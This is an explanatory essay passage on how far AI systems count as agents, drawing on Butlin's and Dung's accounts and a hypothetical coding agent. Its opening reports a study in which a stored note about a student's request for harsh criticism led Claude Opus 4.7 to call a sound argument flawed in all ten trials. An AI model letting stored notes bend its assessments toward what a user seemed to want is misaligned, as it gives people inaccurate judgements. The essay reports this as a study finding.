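A stored note can change an agent's behavior more than the agent's description of itself would suggest. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A student asked the agent for brutally honest criticism, and the agent saved a note about the request. It later assessed a sound business argument that rejected a choice between keeping customers and winning new ones. Without a note, the agent praised the argument for rejecting a false choice and never called this a flaw in ten trials. With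 notes from the student's request, it called this a flaw in all ten trials, and in one reply it called it a straw man.

The agent's judgement differed between the two conditions, although the network was the same. This need not make it a different agent, since people also change their judgements after a conversation. The classical definitions require much less than a fixed personality. To pursue its goal over four hours, the coding agent has to retain the goal and its record of what it has done for that long. It could lose its catchphrase and still finish the work, but if it forgot that it was adding euros, we could no longer say that it was pursuing a single goal throughout.

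### Degrees of agency

Philosophers often set a higher standard. In the standard account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, action depends on acting intentionally, which is closely connected with acting for a reason. On one influential version, the reason combines a goal with a view of how to achieve it. The coding agent's reason might combine the goal of having the shop accept euros with the view that changing the payment code will achieve this. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) suggests that AI agents lack genuine agency because they are not known to have the mental states that such accounts require. But not knowing whether agents have these states does not establish that they lack them, and the Othello and Sokoban networks show that training can produce internal states that function in some ways like beliefs and plans.

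In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for *minimal agency*. He also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

If the coding agent's developers trained its model by rewarding it when its code passed tests, the model learned from the results of its own actions, as Butlin's minimal agents do. The finished product is harder to classify because its weights no longer change. On Butlin's argument, whether it acts for reasons depends on whether it predicts the results of its options and chooses accordingly. Programmers didn't build a search procedure into the model, so researchers would have to test for this as they test for planning.

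Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) gives each system a profile on five dimensions instead of a single verdict. The dimensions are how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how well it plans for the long term, and whether it acts for reasons. The coding agent ranks high for direct effects because its edits change a working shop, while the bare model ranks low because someone else has to act on its reply. Both contain the same network, so they may differ much less in their ability to act for reasons.

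Autonomy is harder to score. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts waiting and asking for clarification as potentially highly agentic, because they keep what the system does in line with its aim and with what it has permission to do. Suppose the coding agent stops to ask how the shop should round prices in euros. Relying on a person might seem to make it less autonomous, but guessing the rule might make it worse at pursuing what the company wanted.

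Dung's account also gives no rule for combining the dimensions. MuZero plans many moves ahead but affects only a game, while the coding agent can affect thousands of customers and may plan much less, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Someone deciding whether to give a system the password to a database should care most about its direct effects and its autonomy. Dung suggests that agency may also matter for a system's moral status, and for that question the ability to act for reasons may matter more than access to a database.
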